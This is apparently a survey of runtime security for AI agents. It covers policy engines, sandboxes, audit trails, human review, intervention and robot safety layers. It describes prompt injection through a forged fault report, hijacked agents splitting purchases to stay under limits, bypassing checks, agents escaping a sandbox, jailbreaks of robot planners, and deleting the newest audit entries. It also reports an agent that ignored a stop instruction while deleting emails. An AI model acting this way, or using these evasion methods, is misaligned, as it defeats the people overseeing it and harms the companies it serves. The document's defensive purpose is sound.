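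Muruaga tested a simpler version that bans combinations of action types. He assumed that the attacker had already taken control of the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used, the checks cut the success rate of attacks that send data outside from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. For other attacks, he also compared each action with the task's declared purpose, which cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. He leaves other tools to validate individual details, so a harmful order can still get through if it fits the declared purpose and forms no banned combination.

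An attacker can also spread the steps across agents and sessions. One agent might read the bank details and leave them in a shared note, and a second agent might email them the next day. Muruaga's guarantees assume that the attacker can't work across sessions. Kaptein and colleagues' shared state could connect the two agents if it also recorded what had gone into the note. In Kyvvu's implementation, updates also take a moment to reach every part of the system, so an agent acting at nearly the same time as another may pass a check based on old information.

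### Fixed rules and model-based guardrails

A guardrail uses fixed rules or another model to check an agent's inputs, plans or actions. The $500 limit is a fixed rule, which researchers call a symbolic guardrail. A separate model might check whether the fault report justifies the proposed order.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how far fixed rules can go. They first searched 80 agent security and safety benchmarks for requirements precise enough to verify. Of these, 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining it. Five benchmarks had general verifiable rules, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job.

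The researchers took the rules from two of those five, an airline booking assistant and an in-car assistant. For a third test, they had language models write rules for a medical records assistant. They sorted 126 requirements by hand and judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Most of these needed only a check on a tool call's details, such as whether a customer owns the ticket the agent is about to cancel. Five of the 93 required the engine to track the order of steps or the flow of information.

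That small number fits poorly with Kaptein and colleagues' claim that the violations organisations care about are properties of sequences of actions. Much of what a company wants from a booking agent seems to concern single calls. But benchmark designers write the rules that are easy to state, and the need for a rule against leaking bank details through two harmless-looking steps is easy to overlook until such a leak happens.

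Fixed rules could not enforce the other 33 requirements, which included keeping a neutral tone, inventing no information, following a conversational procedure and applying common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and enforcing it requires judging what counts as asking. Blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation" would fail a customer who writes "I want my money back".

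Finally, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without guardrails for the enforceable rules. Both versions had the full policy in their prompts.

| Agent's job and model | Tasks | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
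| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails refused every call that broke one of these rules, so the violation rate was necessarily zero. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before. When a guardrail refused a call, it returned an error explaining why, and agents often used the explanation to find a permitted way to finish. The gains in completed tasks were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for airline bookings, where the difference with GPT-5 was one task out of 50. The medical agent also did fairly well with the benchmark's original general-purpose tools, scoring 64%, so part of its gain may reflect a poor starting point.

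Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5 probably break fewer rules stated in a prompt, but fixed rules give the same result for an order whichever model proposes it.

Hong and colleagues object that a model's judgement is probabilistic and adds running costs, though they did not measure the error rates of model-based guardrails. A guardrail model is also exposed to prompt injection, because if it reads the contractor's report, it also reads the hidden instruction and may be misled by it. Still, only a model can judge whether a burning smell is a good reason to order a drive motor. A company can combine fixed rules with a guardrail model by having a rule refuse any order that the model has not approved. This guarantees that the guardrail model checks each order before it goes through, although its judgement may still be wrong.

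### What a sandbox enforces

So far the policy engine has dealt with actions it can recognise, such as an order or an email. If the agent can also run code, it might write a short script to tidy a spreadsheet of part numbers. The engine would receive a single request to run the script, even though the script might then open a thousand files. Kaptein and colleagues note that a policy that treats the whole script as one step cannot detect violations inside the generated code.

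A sandbox works at a lower level. On a modern operating system, a program can't read a disk or use the network directly. It has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can refuse. On Linux, an administrator can limit which folders a program can see, block whole types of system call, cap memory and processor time, and remove every network connection except one. Any program that the script starts inherits these restrictions, so they apply whatever language the model writes in and however many helper programs it launches.

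The spreadsheet script might run in an environment that contains one folder with one file and has no network access. If a hidden instruction makes the agent add a line that copies the company's payroll, the kernel returns an error saying that no such file exists. Joshi and colleagues compare their own policy engine to an operating system, which doesn't stop an attacker from tricking a user into running a malicious program but limits what the program can do once it runs.

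How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on the type of sandbox. Containers are common and lightweight, but they share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and adds another barrier between the program and the host. Any service the sandbox can reach is also a possible way out, as OpenAI found when its agents left ExploitGym through one.

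### Destinations, meanings and keys

The network filter usually comes next. It blocks connections to any destination that isn't on an approved list, so the script can't send files to an unapproved server.

A filter that checks network addresses can't distinguish safe emails from harmful ones if the agent sends all its messages through the company's own mail server. A question to the supplier about a delivery and a message giving a stranger the supplier's bank details both go to that server's address, and encryption hides the rest from the filter. The filter therefore has to allow both messages or block both.

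A gateway that decrypts traffic can read more, but it still needs a way to determine what a request does in the application. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's requests and maps high-level actions, such as making a purchase, to the web requests that carry them out. Somebody has to write these mappings for each website and update them when the site changes. Zhou and Zhang also suggest that every tool come with a description of its possible effects, including what data it may send and to whom. A tool could start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or inputs, and its existing permission would no longer cover what it does.

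The information behind an approval can also change before the action takes place. For example, a policy engine may approve an order because the supplier record lists the warehouse as the delivery address, and someone may edit that record before the order is placed. One system that Zhou and Zhang survey deals with this by identifying the exact object before the decision and confirming, at the moment of use, that the operation reaches that same object.

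Kasselman and colleagues say that an agent's language model must never have access to credentials, since an injected instruction could make it reveal them. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the credential away from the agent. The agent sends the vault a reference to the credential, and the vault either makes the outside call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Inside a large purchasing system, an order may pass through several programs, any of which could leak a token into a log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the original token for one tied to a single transaction when the order enters the system. A thief who found the new token could not use it for another purchase or raise the amount.

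### Every action has to pass the check

All of these guarantees hold only if every action passes through the check, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. A rule against orders above $500 gives no protection if the agent can avoid the check by ordering through the supplier's website in a browser.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent consults the policy engine but could skip this step, from enforced compliance, where no action can happen without the engine's approval. Only enforced compliance provides a guarantee. Guardrails inside the agent's own program are weak because an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them. Out-of-band enforcement instead relies on a component that the agent's own software cannot reach or change.

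A separate policy engine is not enough on its own if an attacker controls the agent's harness. In Oswal and Cadeddu's description, the agent asks the engine for a decision and then "proceeds or does not". Kyvvu's agents also call the engine before each step. Nothing in that exchange alone prevents a compromised harness from ignoring a refusal. The company can close this gap by keeping the purchasing credential in a vault that releases it only for approved orders. The supplier then rejects any order that skips the engine, because it arrives without a valid credential.

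A deployer can test whether every tool call depends on the policy engine by switching the engine off and having the agent try each of its tools. If any call succeeds, for example if an order reaches a dummy supplier, there is a route around the engine. If every call fails, the test still covers only the routes tried, and an agent that can write code may find others. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat enforcement as an assumption about how the company built the system, and recommend restricting or sandboxing code execution where the risk is high.

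This arrangement makes the company's agents less reliable, because when the engine breaks down, the company must either let them act unchecked or stop them all. Oswal and Cadeddu favour stopping them, as do Kaptein and colleagues. An engine fault at night would then leave the warehouse without a working maintenance agent until someone repaired the engine. Oswal and Cadeddu also report that a governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it. They concede that checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its possible actions are few and fixed, it works in one trusted environment, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did.

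### Do strict limits make agents less useful?

People who run agents often object that an agent is valuable because it can work out its own way to solve a problem, and that every restriction rules out some of those ways. Evidence supports this. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo, Muruaga's controls lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, which a maintenance team would notice.

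Hong and colleagues found no such loss, probably because they used a different type of rule. Their guardrails check precise facts about single calls, and the refusal explains what to change. Muruaga's controls work with broad types of action, so a ban on reading confidential data and then sending a message can also block unrelated messages. But clear refusals make it easier for the attacker in Muruaga's threat model, who watches which actions succeed, to find the limits.

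Zhou and Zhang reply to the objection with narrow, temporary permissions, starting with the choice of plan. Suppose the agent could either compare belt prices from lists already on the company's server or upload all its supplier records to an outside analysis service. If the agent chose the upload, a system that grants whatever the chosen plan needs would treat the upload as necessary. It would be better to look first for a plan π that does the job well enough and needs only permissions the agent already has, written A(π) ⊆ G. The agent should ask for more only if there is no such plan.

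They also propose granting authority in stages. The warehouse agent could begin each job with permission to read the fault report, the maintenance history and the stock list. If it finds no spare belt, it asks for permission to buy one from the usual supplier, for at most $200, within the next fifteen minutes. A fixed rule sends larger requests to the supervisor but grants requests of this size automatically, so the agent can still handle routine faults on its own. The permission ends with the purchase, so a hidden instruction that arrives during the next job cannot use it.

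A hijacked agent can make the same request, so security depends largely on the rule that grants it. If the rule approves any belt under $200, an attacker can keep buying belts unless a daily limit applies across all jobs. Someone also has to translate "fix conveyor 7" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but their draft doesn't specify the method. Zhou and Zhang list this translation as an open problem, and they don't measure how much usefulness staged permissions would recover.

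## How do people monitor, stop and investigate a running agent?

A hijacked agent that keeps buying belts for less than $200 breaks no rule until it reaches a daily limit. Someone has to notice the pattern, stop the agent, and then work out what it bought and why. They can do that only if the company set up an audit trail beforehand.

### What the audit trail has to contain

Suppose forty drive motors arrive at the warehouse and nobody remembers ordering them. An investigator needs the fault report exactly as the agent read it, each tool call with its details and result, and the policy engine's decision with the rule behind it. If a person approved the order, the investigator also needs that person's name and a copy of what they saw on the screen. To try to reproduce the order, the investigator needs the version numbers of the model, its standing instructions, the harness, the tools and the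 policy, because a later version may behave differently. The agent's own explanation can suggest where to look, but it isn't reliable evidence.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design that produces one such record per decision. A "reasoning plane" decides on each action, and four other planes carry out the decision on the network, in the identity system, on the computer where the agent runs, and in the data stores. The record holds the full chain of people and agents who delegated authority, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, and a report from each of the four planes on whether it carried out its part of the decision. An auditor can use the record to reproduce the policy decision but not the model's choices, so the audit trail must also keep the model's output.

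A trail is complete only if the agent cannot act without creating an entry. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a recorder that captures the agent's calls and their effects, not the agent's description of them. The warehouse can look for gaps by comparing its trail with the supplier's order book. An order that appears only in the supplier's book was placed through a route that the recorder doesn't cover.

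The audit trail also needs protection from tampering. Dehghantanha points out that attackers may try to cover their tracks and that an insider could switch logging off. The recorder should therefore send its entries to storage that neither the agent nor its administrators can change.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record's contents, and any change to the contents changes the fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

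hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters or removes record 5, the fingerprint in record 6 no longer matches. Tallam tested this by deleting one random record from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions. In the remaining trials, the deleted record was the last one, which no later record refers to. Adding a separate attestation of the latest fingerprint raised detection to 100%.

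An attacker who has just ordered forty motors would want to delete the newest entries rather than random ones, and a chain alone never detects that deletion. The company should therefore save the latest fingerprint elsewhere every few minutes, because entries added since the last copy can still be deleted without detection. A chain also can't expose an entry that was already false when a compromised recorder wrote it.

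Tallam also tested what an auditor can conclude when some records are missing, for example because a supplier won't hand over its own. The aim is to set an outer limit on what the agents could have done. In 1,000 simulated workflows, the limit always included everything the agents had done, and it never widened as more records became available. But Tallam doesn't report how narrow the limits were, and even a limit that included every possible action would pass both tests.

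With a policy of 32 clauses, decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20. All these measurements come from a small working version of the design, in which Tallam simulated the agent and the four enforcement planes. They show that the logic works as intended and takes almost no time. A real system would add delays from networks and databases, which Tallam invites others to measure.

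### The arithmetic of alarms

Nobody can read the whole activity log as it grows, so companies use software to flag suspicious actions. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful, and the software flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones.

Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

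Staff see about 1,010 alerts a day, fewer than one in a hundred of which are real, and the monitor still misses a harmful action every two days. False alarms far outnumber real alerts because harmful actions are so rare, not because the monitor is bad.

A small deployer has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. If the warehouse agent takes 400 actions a day and the same share are harmful, the supervisor gets just four false alarms a day. A harmful action occurs only once every 25 days, though, and by then she has had about a hundred false alarms and may have stopped looking closely.

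In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 16 seconds to judge a request from a bare prompt and 39 seconds with a full log. At those speeds, reviewing 1,010 alerts a day would take between four and a half and eleven hours. Detecting all ten harmful actions would barely help, since it would add only half a real alert a day on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 alerts a day, and about one in eleven of those left would be real.

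A company can also put a second, slower check behind the first. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alerts, staff see about 59 alerts a day, of which eight or nine are real. But the company then misses about three harmful actions every two days, instead of one every two days. Grouping alerts by job also helps, because one hijacked job may set off a dozen. If a fixed rule can refuse an action outright, such as an order to an unlisted address, nobody needs to review an alert about it.

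### Which actions need approval, and what the reviewer must see

Requiring approval gives more protection than an alert, which may arrive after the action has happened, but every request then has to wait for a person. Tallam would require explicit authorisation for irreversible actions. In the warehouse, these might be payments to a new supplier and any message containing bank details. Orders over $500 might also need approval because of their cost, while stock searches can go ahead without it.

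Whether an action needs approval should depend on its effect, whichever tool the agent uses. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval for a $600 order could place three orders of $200 each. Tallam describes a customer-service agent that splits a large refund into small credits. To prevent this, Tallam ties approval to the agent's power to give away money by any route.

Hossain and colleagues tested what a reviewer needs to see to judge an agent's request. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

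Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
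| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last change, which only reorganised the facts, may also have helped, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fullest screens.

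If reviewers using the best screen were as accurate on the 1,010 daily alerts as they were in the experiment, they would stop about seven of the 9.5 unsafe actions and block about 140 harmless ones. They would probably do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while almost none of the actions behind the daily alerts would be.

Many products still show much less than the best screen did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as one that runs a set-up script, rather than its effect on the user's files.

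Approval should also apply only to the exact action shown on the screen. If the supervisor approves one belt and the agent then changes the quantity to ten, the system should ask her again.

### How well people review

In the largest experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command when asked to approve it. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run such a command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

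Anthropic published this study to promote its alternative, a model that reviews each command automatically and that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may take more care with their own systems. Still, placing a person behind the automatic reviewer would have added almost nothing in this study, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

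Something similar may happen over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined over roughly the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study had no direct measure of its quality. The median delay before a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because queues were growing. In a warehouse, a delay like that could leave conveyor 7 out of action overnight, and a manager would soon be tempted to approve belts automatically.

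Reviewers can't easily tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made an error the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing a visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden errors in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. Those groups are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

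Reviewers do even worse when the agent misleads them. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and technical experts were sometimes more vulnerable than others. The warnings that worked interrupted people and took little effort to check. An approval screen that repeats the agent's summary would fail against this kind of attack, which is a good reason to fill the screen with data from the recorder instead.

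*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used manipulative websites themselves with people who supervised an agent using them. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily spare people these decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. People who were asked to review every action blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds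 of the excess actions the assistant asked them about. A company that never wants its agent to email bank details should forbid it in the rules, because a tired supervisor may well approve it when asked.

The evidence favours letting automatic checks handle most actions and asking people to approve only the few serious ones. The company should still measure how well its reviewers do. It can occasionally add a known bad request, connected to a dummy supplier, to the queue and count how often reviewers refuse it. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. However, people will accept only so much work supervising agents. A software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

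### Five ways to intervene

Dependable ways to stop an agent act on the software around the model, because an agent may carry on after being told to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued when she told it to stop.

| Measure | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
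| Pausing | Holds the agent before its next step and saves its state | Orders already placed, and sub-agents outside the pause |
| Withdrawing credentials | Makes other systems refuse the agent's calls | The program itself, and sometimes calls with tokens that haven't expired |
| Isolating | Cuts the agent's network connections | Work on files the agent can still reach |
| Shutting down | Ends the program | Sub-agents on other servers, scheduled jobs and a robot already on its way |
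| Undoing | Reverses earlier actions where possible | Effects that nobody can reverse |

In the case of the forty motors, the supervisor might first withdraw the purchasing credential, because that prevents further orders even if the harness is compromised. She can then pause the agent and copy its working memory before any shutdown, which could destroy the text that misled it. If the agent may be copying data out of the company, isolating it becomes the most urgent step. None of these measures replaces a robot's own emergency stop.

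Tallam includes a milder intervention called narrowing, which removes some of an agent's permissions and lets it continue with the others. The warehouse agent could lose its permission to buy and still read fault reports for the technicians. Narrowing suits an uncertain alert because, if the alert is false, it disrupts the company's work much less than a full stop would.

Undoing an agent's actions takes preparation. Tallam borrows a method from database engineering that pairs each action that changes something with a second action that reverses it. The agent's software saves its state before the first action and runs the reversing actions if something goes wrong. Tallam sorts actions by whether the company can reverse them fully, partly or not at all. Restoring an edited stock count is easy. The company may be able to cancel an order for motors until the supplier ships them, perhaps for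 a fee. Nobody can unsend an email containing a supplier's bank details, and the supplier may have to change its account.

An agent's actions are harder to undo once other agents have relied on them. If a second agent has already ordered parts because of a false stock count, correcting the count doesn't cancel the order. Somebody has to find every later action that relied on the wrong number, which Tallam lists as an open problem.

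Dehghantanha proposes measuring a company's response to an attack by its time-to-contain. If a hijacked agent places one order a minute and staff need half an hour to stop it, the supplier gets thirty orders. A limit of five orders a day would hold the total to five that day, however slowly staff respond. The company should rehearse the whole sequence with a dummy supplier and time it, including at night. It should also give whoever is on call the authority to stop an agent without asking anyone, and a rule for when to do so, which OpenAI's responders lacked in June 2026.

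### Finding out what happened

Once the agent can do no more harm, the investigator copies the audit trail and works backwards from the order. The purchasing entry leads to the model's tool call, which leads to the contractor's fault report and its hidden instruction. The policy entry shows which rule allowed forty motors. If the supervisor approved the order, the saved copy of her screen shows whether she could have known what was wrong.

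The investigator then looks for other damage. The contractor may have filed more reports, and other agents may have read the same one. Dehghantanha warns that attackers can plant instructions in an agent's memory or in the documents it searches, so that the attack returns in later sessions. Restarting the warehouse agent with its old notes could start the orders again. Staff should inspect the saved notes or restore a copy from before the attack, and replace any credential the agent could have revealed.

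A first search may miss something, as Anthropic learned with its own test runs. The warehouse should also ask the supplier for its records, tell anyone whose data got out, and add the forged report to its tests before allowing the agent to make purchases again.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Suppose the warehouse divides the job among several agents. One reads the fault report, another compares prices, and a third places the order. Each can do its part correctly without any of them checking whether a slipping belt requires forty motors.

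*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure by comparing one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each set-up. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 per patient on average.

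With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's results as a single agent or from results on a different task.

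The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Differences in those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This is a correlation, and another model judged the behaviours from transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

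Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file, worked better. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager raised it by about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks.

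The study covers only Claude models, and improving the safety score meant doing worse on the cost target. A safety lead that can change everything also conflicts with least privilege, because an attacker who hijacks it gains control of the whole team's work. The warehouse could let its lead agent inspect and halt any order, but not place or edit one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with so little power, so the warehouse would have to try it on its own jobs. It would also need to name a person who answers for the team, since the lead agent can't be accountable to the supplier or an auditor.

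## What further controls does an agent need when it operates a robot or machine?

If the warehouse agent is paused after sending a robot to conveyor 7, the robot keeps driving because its own controller already has the destination. If a technician steps into the aisle, something on the robot has to apply the brakes in time, whatever the agent, the harness and the network are doing.

The danger of a movement also depends on what is around the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) notes that a command to move forward can be safe in open space and catastrophic near a person. Similarly, the call "send robot 3 to conveyor 7" is routine when the aisle is clear, but dangerous if a technician has taken the cover off the drive and is kneeling in the aisle. A policy engine that checks only the call can't distinguish these cases.

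Some control therefore has to locate the technician, usually with sensors, because no database records where people are standing as definitively as the purchasing system records orders. The scanner may have dust on its window, or a pallet may hide the technician from the camera. A check that relies on these sensors can therefore apply its rules perfectly and still allow a collision.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that software can't simply cancel a physical change and has to make the situation safe again. Even stopping can cause harm. Shutting down a purchasing agent leaves nothing moving, but cutting power to a lift holding a motor two metres up may drop the motor on whoever is below.

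### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot's stopping distance has two parts. It first travels at full speed while the control system reacts, and then slows down as it brakes. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the rate of braking, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s²:

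d = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 ≈ 0.86 m

Even if the robot reacted instantly, it would still travel 0.56 m before stopping. A vendor that shows its software isolating an agent within milliseconds has therefore not shown that a machine stops in time, and isolating the agent may not even trigger the brakes.

Software checks can be fast enough to add almost nothing to this distance. Qin and colleagues found that their checks before an action took 0.47 microseconds on average, and they estimate that message-passing on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. The warehouse robot moves less than a millimetre in that time. But if it had to wait two seconds for a language model to respond before braking, it would travel 3 m during the wait and 3.56 m in total.

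Reducing the speed helps more than a faster check, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.75 m/s the robot stops in 0.29 m, a third of the original distance. An engineer can also rearrange the formula to find the highest safe speed for a clear distance D:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

If the robot's sensors reach only half a metre past a blind corner, its speed limit is about 1.07 m/s. Its controller can enforce that limit without any information about the robot's task.

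This calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. The robot takes 0.95 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s, and a technician walking towards it at the same speed covers another 1.4 m in that time. The robot must therefore detect her when they are at least 2.3 m apart, plus a margin for sensor error. The vendor Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* adds the area that a humanoid robot would sweep if it fell over.

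### The layers between a plan and the motors

No single check can cover all of this. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates three requirements: a movement must stay within physical limits, the decision must suit the situation, and the behaviour must match what people intend and expect. In the warehouse, five layers of controls could together cover these requirements.

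| Layer | What it checks | How it works | Does it use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | Whether the planned steps are dangerous in this place | A model interprets the rules and fixed logic applies them | Partly |
| Task authority | Whether someone approved this job for this robot | Signed permissions and fixed rules | No |
| Motion limits | Speed, force and position | Limits in the robot's controller | Usually not |
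| Independent safety controller | Whether a person is too close or a part has failed | A separate processor connected to the scanner and brakes | No |
| Emergency stop | Whether someone has pressed the button | A dedicated safety circuit | No |

The upper layers use more information but take longer. The plan check can consider the open drive cover and the purpose of the job, but it may need several seconds. The safety controller detects only that something is inside its protective zone, and it applies the brakes within a fraction of a second.

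Engineers keep AI out of the lowest layers because they need to predict what happens when a component fails. A controller that brakes whenever the scanner detects an object within a set distance has few inputs and one response, so engineers can disconnect the scanner, cut a wire or block the lens and confirm that the robot stops in each case. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that the safety system must behave predictably even when AI perception fails, and notes that neural models are not inherently deterministic.

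Determinism alone wouldn't be enough, though. A neural network can give the same answer to the same image every time and still miss a technician in an unusual posture. Nobody can list in advance all the images on which it will fail.

The safety controller also needs its own processor, so that a crash or a hijacked agent can't disable it. This is out-of-band enforcement applied to a machine. A basic laser scanner gives some protection against prompt injection, because it measures distances and doesn't interpret text.

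A simple scanner stops the robot for a cardboard box as readily as for a person, and frequent stops tempt staff to loosen the limits. AI perception can help if its authority is limited. It might recognise a technician from far away and signal the robot to slow down early, but it should not be able to raise the speed limit or cancel a stop. Qin and colleagues cite an older design called Simplex, in which a highly assured controller can override a more capable but less verified one.

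Keeping AI out of the lower control layers is harder in a humanoid. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), developers now train neural networks in simulation to control a humanoid's whole body, including its balance and collision avoidance. A humanoid may need such a network just to stop without falling over, so a claim that the lower layers contain no AI needs checking for each type of robot.

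### Turning safety rules into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots controlled by language models. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language, such as a rule against harming people, and describes the commands the robot accepts. During operation, the robot builds a map of the places and objects around it. A second language model uses the rules and the map to determine what each rule means in that place. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence it directly.

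The second model writes its answers in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen always, never, or before something else. For the warehouse, it might produce two formulas:

G ¬goto(cage)

¬goto(aisle_7) U inspect(aisle_7)

In the first, G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not", so the robot must never drive into the locked cage. In the second, U stands for "until", so the robot must inspect aisle 7 from outside before it enters. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" (∧), which means a plan has to satisfy every one:

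φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Ordinary software then converts φ_safe into an automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, and feeds in the planned commands one at a time. A plan to inspect aisle 7 and then enter it ends in an accepting state, so RoboGuard passes it unchanged. A plan to enter the aisle before inspecting it ends in a rejecting state, so RoboGuard discards it and returns the safety specification for the robot to follow instead. The robot could satisfy that specification by inspecting the aisle and going no further, which would be safe but might leave the pulley unphotographed.

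Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the safety rules in φ_safe, whatever the original plan was. The proof can't show that these are the right rules, because they come from a language model and a map.

To test RoboGuard, the researchers chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, and wrote ten versions of a request for each. They ran these 70 requests in three types of simulated environment with randomised maps, giving 210 trials for each kind of attack. GPT-4o served as both the robot's planner and RoboGuard's second model.

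The unguarded planner complied with the harmful requests only 1.3% of the time when they were made directly, but 92.3% of the time when an automated method searched for wording that would overcome the model's training. RoboGuard cut the second rate to 2.3%. Attackers who could adapt to RoboGuard and see its internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. Because the fall from 92% to below 2.5% was measured under deliberate attack, it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary request leads to a dangerous plan.

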